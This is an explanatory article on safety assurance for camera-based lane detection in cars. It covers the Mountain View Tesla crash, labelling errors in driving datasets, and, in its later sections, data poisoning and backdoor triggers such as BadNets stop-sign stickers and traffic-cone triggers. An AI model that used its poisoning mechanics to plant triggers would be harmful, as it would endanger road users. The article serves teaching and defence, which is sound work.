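# Safety assurance for camera-based driving perception and the integrity of its training data

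## How a car steers by camera and how it learns to

Many new cars can keep to their lane on a motorway without the driver turning the wheel. Most do this with a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Each example is a road image with an answer attached, called a label or annotation, such as the coordinates of every lane boundary. The network learns what a lane is only from these labelled images, so gaps or mistakes in them can later cause steering mistakes.

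Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that such a car is acceptably safe for a stated use. An engineer can check a conventional part, such as a brake hose, against a drawing. No drawing exists for a network with millions of learned numbers, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what engineers should use instead.

### The levels of automation

How much a steering mistake matters depends partly on who is watching the road. The standard scale for driving automation, from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) applied it to Tesla's Autopilot in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its report on a fatal crash in California. Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, is a Level 1 system by itself, and so is the cruise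 control that manages speed and following distance. Together they make a Level 2 system, in which the driver must watch the road all the time and be ready to take over. Everything up to Level 2 is driver assistance. From Level 3 upward, the system drives without constant supervision under stated conditions, and this is usually called automated driving.

A driving system's operational design domain is the range of roads, weather, light and speeds its makers built it for. Nothing guarantees that the car stays within that domain. Tesla told owners that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, but they could switch it on wherever the software could detect lane markings.

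### From camera frame to steering wheel

The camera delivers many images a second, and one of the first things the software does is shrink each one. In *Spatial As Deep*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) introduced a lane-detection network called SCNN and a large dataset called CULane. They rescaled their images from 1640 pixels wide and 590 high to 800 by 288 for the network, which cut the number of pixels by about three-quarters.

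The next step is lane detection, which finds the boundaries of the traffic lanes in the image. For each of up to four boundaries, SCNN produces a map of the probability that each pixel lies on that boundary. It also estimates the probability that the boundary exists. If that estimate is above 0.5, the software finds the most probable pixel in every twentieth row of the map and draws a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through those pixels.

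The car then needs a path. In *WIP*, a 2022 work-in-progress paper, Sato and Chen connected several lane detectors to the steering code of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their desired path was the line midway between the left and right boundaries, so a 60 cm error in one boundary moves the path by 30 cm. If both boundaries jump sideways together, the path jumps the same distance.

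A method called model predictive control turns the path into a steering command. The controller calculates where the car would go over the next few moments under different sequences of steering inputs and picks the sequence that keeps the car closest to the path. It applies the first part of that sequence, then starts again when new lane lines arrive.

No step in this basic chain checks the detected lines against the road, so the controller uses the midpoint between the boundaries even when the boundaries are wrong. Production cars add other inputs. Autosteer in the 2017 Tesla Model X, for example, also used radar, ultrasonic sensors and the position of the vehicle in front. Manufacturers differ on how far a car should rely on cameras alone.

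A camera system has to find more than lane boundaries. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists three-dimensional objects (including other vehicles and pedestrians), traffic lights, traffic signs and free space, meaning road surface the car could drive on. Each of these needs its own labels, and those labels can be wrong. Lanes are the easiest case to follow because a wrong line leads so directly to a wrong steering angle.

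### Four families of lane detector

Lane detectors differ mainly in the form of their output. Some, such as SCNN, use segmentation, which classifies every pixel as lane boundary or background. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Baidu's Apollo driving software also uses segmentation, and a reverse-engineering study cited by Sato and Chen found it in the Tesla Model S. Segmentation takes a lot of computation, most of it on background, and needs an extra step to turn the marked pixels into curves.

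Row-by-row classification relies on the fact that a lane line in a forward-facing image runs away from the car and crosses each row of pixels about once. The network therefore only has to predict one position per row for each line. UltraFast, a detector of this kind, runs at more than 300 frames a second, compared with 75 for one of the segmentation models. However, *GFSR* (2026) points out that a single position per row poorly describes a line that curves sharply or branches.

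Polynomial methods output only the coefficients of a curve, for instance a, b, c and d in x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, where y is the image row and x the sideways position. OpenPilot used this approach, which needs little enough computation to run on a smartphone-like device without a graphics processor. However, an error in one coefficient bends the whole line, and *CLRKDNet* (2024) identifies sensitivity to such errors as the method's weakness. Sato and Chen mention another weakness, which is that these networks are biased toward straight lines because most of the lines in their training images are straight. This bias can arise even when every image is labelled correctly.

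Anchor-based detectors start from a set of straight candidate lines laid across the image, score each candidate, and shift its points sideways until it fits. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020) introduced one such detector, LaneATT, which runs at over 170 frames a second. Classifications vary, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a fifth family, keypoint detectors, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. These detectors find scattered points on the markings and group them into lines.

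Sato and Chen used one detector from each of the four families to steer a simulated car along 20 recorded highway drives. All four detectors had been trained on TuSimple, a public set of highway images. The last column below gives the share of drives in which the simulated car, without any interference, strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's track.

| Family | Detector | Accuracy on TuSimple | Drives that strayed |
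|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel segmentation | SCNN | 96.53% | 30% |
| Row-by-row classification | UltraFast | 95.87% | 25% |
| Polynomial curves | PolyLaneNet | 88.62% | 5% |
| Anchors | LaneATT | 95.63% | 20% |

The detector that was least accurate on images stayed closest to the human driver's path. This result is weak on its own. There were only 20 drives, so each accounts for five percentage points, and the recordings came from a different dataset than the training images. Sato and Chen also attribute some of the failures to an inexact motion model and to human drivers who did not keep to the middle of the lane. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a benchmark score as a measure of driving performance.

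### How quickly a wrong line becomes a lane departure

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, with 0.9 m to spare on each side. It is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a detection error tilts its planned path by a small angle, and it follows the tilted path. Its sideways speed is its forward speed times the sine of the angle:

- At 1 degree, 30 × sin 1° is about 0.52 m/s, and the car leaves its lane after about 1.7 seconds.
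- At 5 degrees, 30 × sin 5° is about 2.6 m/s, and the car leaves its lane after about 0.34 seconds.

Sato and Chen used a tighter margin of 0.735 m, which corresponds to a wider vehicle, and an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. With those figures, the same formula implies that a car with a steady heading error above roughly 0.6 degrees reaches the line before an average driver has reacted. An error that small would be hard to notice in a single picture.

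The calculation is deliberately crude and omits most of what keeps real cars in their lanes. It assumes that the error lasts, but at 20 frames a second, a 1-degree error in a single frame moves the car sideways less than 3 cm. Many systems also smooth their output over time or take in several frames at once, as the network in *Efficient Sequential Neural Network with Spatial-Temporal Attention and Linear LSTM* (2026) does. The controller replans continually, so it steers the car back once the detector finds the true lines again. At Level 2, a driver should also have hands on the wheel.

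Smoothing and replanning work best against errors that come and go. They are less effective against an error the network has learned, because the same kind of scene can produce the same wrong line in frame after frame. Averaging does not remove such an error, so the controller keeps following the wrong line. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar problem by rendering 14 kinds of misleading but natural road appearance, including shadows, reflections and tyre marks, in a driving simulator. On average, lane detectors' accuracy fell by 5.27% and their F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented lanes, fell by 10.49%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.20%. These figures are averages over images, and detection errors do not always lead to a crash, but when Zhang and colleagues ran OpenPilot in simulation under such conditions, some of its wrong decisions led to accidents.

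### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left. A gore, a paved triangle that traffic is not supposed to enter, separated the exit lane from the through lane. It was 630 feet (192 m) long, with white lines along its sides and no markings inside. A concrete barrier stood at its far end, behind a crash attenuator, a steel cushion that absorbs impacts.

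The NTSB established the sequence of events from the car's log. About 560 feet (170 m) and 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore and about centred between its two white lines, as though they marked a lane. The cruise control no longer detected the vehicle it had been following and began accelerating from 62 mph toward the 75 mph the driver had set. Tesla had not designed the collision warning or automatic braking to recognise a crash attenuator, and neither activated. The car struck the attenuator at 70.8 mph (114 km/h), and the 38-year-old driver died in hospital.

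Investigators never established exactly why the car steered left, but they attributed the movement to limitations in the vision system's processing software. The gore's right-hand line had worn and faded over the first half of its length, while the left-hand line was much easier to see. Tesla's engineers surmised that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, had identified a "stronger lane line" on the left side of the gore, or both. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the NTSB's material, about 3.5 seconds before impact the car reacquired a right-hand line with high confidence while it tracked both edges of the gore, which were the wrong pair of lines. The sun was low and slightly to the left; investigators judged that it caused a human eye no more than discomfort, but they could not determine its effect on the camera. The absence of stripes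 inside the gore probably did not contribute, and Tesla stated that stripes would have made no difference to the software then in the car.

The driver did not brake or steer. A game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the car detected no hand pressure on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. Logs suggest that Autosteer had pulled left in the same area on 27 February and 19 March, and both times he corrected it within two seconds. On the second occasion he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The driver's attention accounts for much of the difference between those two harmless occurrences of the fault and the fatal one.

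According to the NTSB's finding of probable cause, Autopilot steered into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too heavily on the automation. The agency added that the car's monitoring of the driver was ineffective. It also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired the attenuator, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier. NTSB (2026), which also criticises Ford's partial automation, again lists the limitations of driver monitoring, together with insufficient federal oversight.

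The investigation of the Mountain View crash found software limits, worn paint, an inattentive driver and a broken barrier, but no sign that anyone had poisoned the training data by tampering with images or labels. The crash is indirectly relevant to training data because a lane detector has to learn from examples how to choose correctly between a faint line and a bold one.

### From the road to the training set and back

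The images that train a lane-detection network pass through several stages, and something can go wrong at each. Abbaspour and colleagues start before any driving, by specifying which countries, weather and light the dataset must cover and how many distinct signs and signals it must contain. The next stage is collection. For CULane, Pan and colleagues mounted cameras on six vehicles with different drivers in Beijing, recorded more than 55 hours of video on different days, and extracted 133,235 frames.

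Selection decides which frames the network will learn from. Consecutive video frames are often nearly identical, especially when the car is standing still. In *CLRerNet* (2023), removing near-duplicates from CULane's 88,880 training frames left 55,698, or 62.7%. A detector trained on the smaller set did slightly better, with an F1 score of 80.86 instead of 80.30, so the number of images is a poor measure of how much a network can learn from them.

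People or software then mark the lane lines in each image. Pan and colleagues annotated CULane by hand with cubic splines, and their rules required considerable judgement. Where a vehicle hid a marking or traffic had worn it away, they drew the line where the context suggested it should be. They left out lanes on the far side of a barrier and labelled at most four lines per image, the ones that matter most for driving. Another team could reasonably have chosen other rules, and a network trained on its labels would behave differently. Developers often buy annotation from outside services, as Han and colleagues observe, and software now does a growing share of it. In LLAMAS, another public dataset, the labels came automatically from detailed maps.

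Resizing comes next. The labels have to shrink together with the images, and the network never receives the picture that the annotator looked at, only a reduced version of it. Training itself is a search for the internal numbers, written θ, that make the network's output differ as little as possible from the labels, on average over the whole dataset:

min over θ of the average of L( f_θ(image), label )

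Here f_θ(image) is the network's prediction and L, the loss, measures how far it lies from the label. The formula compares the prediction only with the label, not with the road itself, so a wrong label pushes the network toward the wrong line just as hard as a correct one would push it toward the right line. A few scattered errors tend to average out, but errors that always occur in the same kind of scene do not, because those scenes have few or no correct labels to counteract them.

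Before release, developers test the network on images they kept out of training. The two most widely used public datasets for this, TuSimple and CULane, are quite different.

| | TuSimple | CULane |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 6,408 | 133,235 |
| Training / validation / test | 3,626 / none / 2,782 | 88,880 / 9,675 / 34,680 |
| Image size in pixels | 1280 × 720 | 1640 × 590 |
| Scenes | Highway, light traffic, medium to good weather | City, rural and highway roads around Beijing |
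| Hidden or worn-away lines | No labels, according to Pan and colleagues | Labels drawn from context |

TuSimple consists of one-second clips of 20 frames, with only the last frame labeled. It has no official validation set, so researchers often hold back some of the training images for this purpose; *CLRNet* (2022) uses 358. CULane's makers sorted its scenes into one normal and eight difficult categories, such as crowded roads, night and dazzling light, and the difficult ones make up 72.3%. Both sets are small compared with what companies hold. *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving* (2015) describes a set of over 616,000 frames with lane annotations, and according to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had collected data from more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

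The scoring rule matters as much as the images. CULane's official measure draws the predicted and labelled lines as stripes 30 pixels wide and counts a hit if they overlap by more than half of their combined area. For two parallel stripes d pixels apart, that ratio is (30 − d)/(30 + d), which is above one half when d is less than 10. A prediction can therefore be almost 10 pixels off along its whole length and still count as fully correct. The same pixel error covers a small distance on the road near the bonnet but a large one far ahead.

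The manufacturer then releases the trained network to the cars, now often over a wireless connection, and this step can also fail. In the nine days before the Mountain View crash, Tesla tried 13 times to send that car a newer version of its vision software, and every attempt failed because of poor connectivity. The NTSB does not know whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash.

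Once cars are on the road, developers look for wrong predictions and labelling errors, send those images back for relabelling, retrain the network and redeploy it. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel. It improves the dataset, but it also means that new images and labels keep coming in after any one-off inspection.

### Data integrity, poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data integrity means that images, labels and their records are complete and that nobody has altered them by accident or without authority. It is narrower than data quality. A dataset that has no images of snow, or in which annotators misplaced a line when they first labelled it, can have perfect integrity and still produce a dangerous car. Checking integrity depends on provenance, the record of where each image and label came from and who has changed it since.

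Data poisoning is a deliberate breach of integrity in which someone adds or alters training images or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. The most discussed result is a backdoor, a learned fault that stays hidden on normal images and appears when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is in view. The trigger can be an ordinary object. Han and colleagues used a certain arrangement of traffic cones when they first showed backdoors in lane detectors. A lane detector with a backdoor gives the correct boundaries for a clean image and wrong ones for the same scene once it contains the trigger.

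Backdoors worry testers because a network that has one can still have high clean accuracy, the score on ordinary test images without a trigger. The usual test before release may therefore find nothing. Poisoning differs from the attacks that Sato and Chen studied, in which someone paints or lays a misleading pattern on the road. Those attacks can work even when the training data is sound, so guarding the dataset would not stop them.

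### End-to-end models

A newer alternative to the chain from lane lines to path to steering is the end-to-end model, a single trained system that turns camera images into a planned path. Abbaspour and colleagues sort these models into three families. Some, such as UniAD and VAD, still produce recognisable intermediate results like objects and map lines. Others have no explicit perception step. The newest are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on both pictures and text, output a trajectory, and can add an explanation in words. Training everything together is attractive because less information is lost between separate modules and fewer small errors build up from one to the next.

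End-to-end training changes data checking mainly because it uses a different kind of label. A lane label is a line drawn on an image, so a second person can check it against the image. Much end-to-end training instead teaches the model to imitate the path a driver took. If that driver habitually cuts corners, the data is faulty, and an annotator looking at a single frame is unlikely to notice. Some recent datasets add written reasoning that links the visible scene to the driving decision. Reviewers can check this reasoning, but it can also contain errors.

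The finished model is also harder to examine. With a separate lane detector, investigators can ask which lines the software found, as the NTSB did. A model without explicit perception may produce only a path, leaving no lines to recover. Researchers have not yet agreed on common measures for testing. Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language driving models on their set of misleading scenes and found an average drop of 2.03% in a score that a language model assigns to the answers. Comparing this with the 5.27% loss for conventional lane detectors cannot show which kind of car would have stayed in its lane, because the first figure is based on written answers and the second on the position of lines.

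## The view that ordinary data faults are the main danger

Many safety engineers think most of the danger comes from accidental faults in the data rather than from attacks. They argue first that poisoning a dataset takes a motive, access and some skill, while a tired annotator, a vague labelling rule or a loose camera bracket can spoil one by accident. A large dataset offers hundreds of thousands of chances for each of these accidents.

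For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe about what goes wrong when people label data for automated driving. They sorted the answers into 18 recurring types of error. None is sabotage, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the interviews were about annotation errors. Practitioners who later reviewed the list picked out systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing rare cases as the most damaging.

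### Why a consistent error does more harm than a random one

Suppose annotators place a lane line with a random error of about 10 pixels, sometimes too far left and sometimes too far right. Training pulls the network toward the average label for scenes that look alike, and the average of n such labels is typically off by 10/√n pixels, which is 1 pixel for 100 images. If the annotators always place the line 10 pixels too far left, the average is still 10 pixels off however many images there are.

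Random errors average out only partly, though. Averaging needs mistakes in both directions and many similar images, which rare scenes lack. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels if it trains for too long.

A motorway exit shows what happens when the mistakes lean one way. Call the correct position of the through lane's boundary 0, and suppose the exit's own line lies a distance d to the side. Annotators have followed the wrong line in a share q of the exit images. The images otherwise look alike, so the network has to give one answer, p, for all of them. If it trains on squared error, its average loss is

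(1 − q)p² + q(p − d)²

This is smallest where the slope, 2(1 − q)p + 2q(p − d), equals zero, which gives p = qd. The network draws a line between the two real ones, where there may be no paint at all. A network that learns a probability for each candidate line and picks the likeliest behaves differently. It learns the probabilities 1 − q and q, so it chooses the correct line while q is below one half and the wrong line once q is above it. With d = 2 m:

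| Share labelled wrongly (q) | Error, trained on squared error | Error, picking the likeliest line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 m | 0 |
| 30% | 0.6 m | 0 |
| 45% | 0.9 m | 0 |
| 55% | 1.1 m | 2 m |
| 90% | 1.8 m | 2 m |

If only one boundary is wrong, the planned path moves by half the error. At q = 55%, a car with 0.9 m to spare on each side stays in its lane if the network was trained with squared error, because the path moves 0.55 m. It leaves the lane if the network picks the most likely line, because the path then moves 1 m. Bad labels have no effect on a network of this second kind while they are a minority, but they cause the full error once they become the majority.

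The danger depends on the share of mislabelled images among those that look alike to the network, which can be far higher than the share in the whole dataset. If 1% of CULane's training images showed exits and annotators had mislabelled 55% of those, about 489 images would be faulty. The dataset would be 99.45% correct, but a network picking the most likely line would still choose the wrong one at every such exit. Testing might not reveal the fault, because test labels usually come from the same annotators following the same rules. A network that repeats their mistake would then score better than one that finds the real line.

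### Missing labels

Most detectors treat any unlabelled part of an image as background, so when an annotator overlooks a motorcycle, training penalises the network for finding it. These mistakes do not cancel out, because annotators miss objects far more often than they label ones that are not there. Similarly, if annotators leave the lane line out of most images of a certain kind, a detector such as SCNN will probably estimate that no boundary exists in such images and give the car no line.

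*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) compares the effects of inaccurate, false and missing labels, which its experiments deliberately introduced into training sets. Missing labels did the most harm on every dataset.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) describe an early audit of driving data in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. Their software learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for a car, a truck or a pedestrian. It then runs a trained detector over each scene and looks for objects that the detector tracks steadily, with a plausible size and speed, but that no human has labelled. A person checks the most suspicious cases. A manual search of the validation set of Lyft's public driving data found labelling errors in 32 of its 46 scenes. A full check of one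 15-second scene from their own organisation's data found 24 objects that the annotators had missed, 18 of which the software had found. The software also found a motorcycle, close to the car and visible for less than a second, that both the annotators and the organisation's own auditors had missed. Leading commercial vendors had labelled both datasets.

More recent audits have concentrated on KITTI, a public set of 7,481 labelled street images from 2012. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several people search each image for pedestrians that nobody had marked yet, and found that at least 18% of the original labels were missing or inaccurate. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven classes of object and to Cityscapes, another street dataset. Annotators put a point on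 every possible object in three successive passes, then drew a box around each, and at least 11 people voted on what each box contained. Experts separately checked 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for anything still missing.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the original labels | 39,597 | 62,649 |
| Objects after re-annotation | 63,348 | 65,856 |
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
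| Visible objects still missing afterwards | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, missing from the original | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced boxes, same restriction | 5.5% | 2.1% |

(The last two rows are percentages of the original number of labels.)

The audit's 41.5% for KITTI includes objects left unlabelled on purpose, in regions the dataset's makers had marked "don't care". Many of the other missing objects are tiny or half hidden. The 2.4% is closer to what matters for braking, and it still amounts to 961 clear objects, or about one for every eight images.

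The audit also shows how thoroughly a network learns its annotators' habits. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the corrected ones. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that detectors trained on KITTI had become biased toward its original labels. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the corrected labels, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects missing from the original labels.

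Software that looks for such errors cannot yet replace people. The best method in the 2026 audit was one of the simplest. It sorted all detections that matched no label by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its warnings were correct. Developers had mostly tuned the more elaborate methods on artificial errors. Low-quality relabelling can also introduce more errors than it removes, according to the 2025 audit.

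### Displaced lines and inconsistent rules

Lane labels have been checked less systematically than boxes around cars. The best recent account is *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey that drew the published labels of many road datasets over the original images. In BDD100K, some lane labels are drawn away from the real boundary or where there is no marking, and one joins two different lines on either side of a passing obstruction. At a fork, a label that joins two lines this way could lead from the through lane into the exit.

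VIL-100 has 10,000 images from 100 videos, and 175 of the images have no lane labels although the lines are plainly visible and labelled in neighbouring frames. In OpenLane, the label for the same painted line can change length or type between consecutive frames, or be missing from one of them. The survey also found an unlabelled red arrow in LISA, a traffic-light dataset, and this sort of omission could teach a car to ignore a red light. Apart from the VIL-100 count, these are examples picked out by eye, and the survey had only a sample of the BDD100K data. The examples prove that the faults exist but give little indication of how common they are.

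Some labels disagree because of the labeling rules, even when every annotator works carefully. At an exit, one team may continue the through lane's boundary across the gap, while another may stop at the last paint. At road works, temporary lines often run beside the old ones, and the instructions have to say whether to label every visible line or only those in force. CULane labels worn-away lines and TuSimple does not, so merging the two sets would produce contradictory training labels. Each of these choices produces a q well above zero in the scenes where a car most needs a clear answer.

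According to Saeeda and colleagues, annotators often receive an incomplete version of the requirements after a carmaker writes them and a supplier rewrites them. One annotation expert complained about 140-page guidelines. Another interviewee had worked with a category list from the United States that left out trams.

### Calibration, timing and compression

An annotator's correct label can end up in the wrong place when software projects it into the camera image from another sensor or a map. If the camera's recorded direction is off by half a degree, the label for a lane line 50 m ahead shifts sideways by 50 × tan 0.5°, or about 0.44 m. A 50-millisecond delay between the sensors shifts the label just as far if the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, because the car rotates half a degree in that time. The error is consistent because the same camera mount or clock affects every image from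 that car.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found timing faults in widely used public datasets. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, sweeps across the scene, so it records different objects, or different parts of one object, at slightly different moments. At ten sweeps a second, a vehicle moving at 25 m/s travels 2.5 m during one sweep. In the datasets tested, which included Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, the boxes that mark objects were misplaced by up to 2.5 m, with the worst errors on fast-moving objects. Correcting the boxes changed benchmark results by more than a new method typically improves them. A planner that learns from such labels could misjudge how soon an oncoming car will arrive.

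Differences in sensor position can also cause labelling faults. In nuScenes, another public dataset, annotators labelled any object that at least one lidar or radar point had hit, and the lidar sits well above the cameras. The survey of street datasets found labels on vehicles that the cameras could not see. Such labels train a camera network to report vehicles for which it has no evidence, which could lead to unnecessary braking.

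Lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, can damage an image while leaving its label intact. Abbaspour and colleagues accept it if the features that the model needs survive. That condition is hard to meet for lane lines, because a worn marking far down the road may be only a pixel or two wide and barely lighter than the asphalt, so compression can easily remove it as unimportant texture. If that happens, the label still marks a line there, and the network learns to guess its position from whatever else is in view. A mismatch can also arise when a network trains on compressed images but receives uncompressed ones in the car.

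### Missing conditions and familiar roads

A dataset whose labels are all correct can still be dangerous because of what it leaves out. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night. Public datasets support this to some extent. Four-fifths of VIL-100's images show highways, and about 90% of OpenLane's lane labels belong to three of its 14 line types. nuScenes includes some bad weather but consists mainly of normal conditions in two cities.

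Training minimises the average error over all images, so if wet nights make up 1% of the images, they have about 1% of the influence. A network that fails on all of them can still score 99% on a test set with the same mix. But on a wet night, every frame from the car's camera shows those conditions, and the lane lines the network detects may be wrong for the whole journey.

Overlap between training and test locations can hide the other faults. If the test images come from places that the network saw in training, it can score well by remembering those places, and developers may release a system that fails on unfamiliar roads. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap in datasets for networks that draw a local map, including lane dividers, from camera images. In nuScenes, 79% of validation images and 86% of test images were within 5 m of a training image. In Argoverse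 2, the figures were 45% and 42%.

The study then divided both datasets again so that training and test locations no longer overlapped. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-based method on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset, but only from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Two other results also suggest memorisation. One network trained on the original division correctly drew a side road that was hidden in every camera image. Adding more frames from the same training drives raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points when the locations overlapped, but by at most 0.7 when they did not.

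These networks produce top-down maps, so the figures do not apply directly to lane detection in a single image. The mechanism still applies, because any network can recognize a familiar stretch of road by its buildings and signs. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same after the change. A test that overlaps with the training data can therefore still show which of two networks is better, but it is a poor predictor of how well either will perform in a new place.

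### Labels made by other models

Developers increasingly use one model to label the images that train another. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), for example, replaces human labels with labels from large pretrained models. Abbaspour and colleagues report that one such model reduces the manual work of outlining objects by 33–36% with almost the same accuracy. Machine labels can even be better than human ones. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) used a model trained on pictures and text to estimate the dimensions of vehicles, and for some partly hidden vehicles its estimates were more accurate than those of annotators who had lidar.

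The worry is that a single labelling model repeats the same error whenever it processes the same kind of scene, whereas the errors of many human annotators vary. In a small example from the 2026 study, the model gave vehicles their factory dimensions, which leave out mirrors and antennas, while the human labels in Waymo's public dataset may include them. Either rule is defensible, but a network that learned the factory widths would slightly underestimate the full width of every car. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees warned that underestimating size causes trouble in collision avoidance.

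According to the survey of street datasets, the software that labels lanes in OpenLane joins fragments of line and smooths them, which could create false connections or erase small but important details. If the same software also labels the test images, the test will not reveal these errors.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but reviewers tend to agree with the labels they are shown. Saeeda and colleagues heard of annotators who "over-trusted tool outputs". Penquitt and colleagues measured a similar effect by showing a suggested class to some annotators and not to others. The suggestion raised the probability that annotators chose that class by 6.1 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 16.8 on images of kitchen objects, but it had no such effect on KITTI. Reviewers seem to rely on the machine most when the image is ambiguous, which is also when the machine is most likely to be wrong.

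Automatic review also misses some errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models to check the KITTI dataset and found 39 previously unreported errors. Without extra training, the models were good at detecting wrong classes but poor at detecting misplaced boxes. This weakness matters for lane labels, which depend almost entirely on position.

### What a clean-up can miss

The audits support the engineers' claim that accidental faults are common. They found such faults in every driving dataset described here, including those labelled by professional vendors. None of the audits reported a planted fault, but none was designed to look for one. The engineers' claim that accidental faults also do more harm is harder to establish, because the audits measure wrong labels and lost benchmark points, not crashes. A planted error may also do more harm than an accidental one, because an attacker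 can choose the error that would hurt most.

Security researchers reply that a dataset cleaned of accidental errors can still contain planted ones. In the exit example, accidental errors sit among all the correctly labelled exit images, and every correction lowers q. If someone ties a wrong label to an unusual object, there may be no correctly labelled images of that object, so q is close to 100% from the start, even with very few images. Correcting thousands of ordinary mistakes elsewhere leaves q unchanged.

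Random inspection offers limited help when so few images are planted. If 50 of CULane's 88,880 training images were planted, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have a 57% chance of seeing none of them. An auditor who saw one might well correct it as an ordinary mistake and never look for the other 49.

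## The view that deliberate poisoning must be guarded against

Someone who poisons a dataset can choose the error, the scene in which it occurs and, by placing the trigger on the road, when it occurs. Security researchers argue that this can make a handful of planted images more harmful than thousands with accidental errors. Their evidence comes from experiments, none of which shows that anyone has poisoned the training data for a production car. The first involved stickers on stop signs.

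### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg examined what could go wrong when a company pays someone else to train its network. They used a public set of 8,612 American road images, with signs classed as stop, speed-limit or warning. They superimposed a picture about the size of a sticky note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) on some of the signs, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

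The three resulting detectors, one for each sticker, misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data. A buyer who looked only at the average would probably have accepted all three. However, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% for the detector trained with the bomb sticker. When Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, their detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

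The sticker alone does not explain these errors. In a variant of the attack that planted random wrong labels, the detector trained on clean data still classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the poisoned detector.

The backdoor also partly survived when the network was reused. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on American signs, kept its image-processing layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, compared with 72.7% for one built the same way from an unpoisoned network. When the sticker was present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the unpoisoned version. A developer whose own images are all sound can therefore still get a weakened backdoor from a downloaded network.

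In this experiment the attacker ran the whole training process. In most of the later studies of lane detection, the attacker has less power and can usually change only some images and labels.

### How a network learns the rule and the exception

In the motorway exit example, the correct boundary is again at 0, but this time a share r of the training images contains the same unusual object, and the label on each of those images puts the line a distance d to the side. If a network trained on squared error could not detect the object, it would, as before, draw the line at rd in every image, with an average loss of r(1 − r)d². If 100 of 3,626 images were poisoned and d were 2 m, the line would move by 5.5 cm in every image and the loss would be about 0.11 m².

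But the network can see the object, so the average loss splits into two parts:

(1 − r) × (loss on images without the object) + r × (loss on images with it)

The network can make both parts of the loss small at once by drawing the true line when the object is absent and the false line when it is present. In this example, the loss then falls to zero. The backdoor is compatible with good performance on ordinary images, so clean accuracy can stay high.

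In a simplified account of training, the network first learns the normal rule, which applies to 97% of the images, and this removes most of the loss. The poisoned images then have the largest remaining errors. They all share an object that almost no other image contains, so learning a response to that object corrects all of them together, without the network having to memorise each one. The response also works on roads the network has never seen. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such a response in their sign detector, where three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer were active only when the sticker was in view.

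### Twenty images among 3,626

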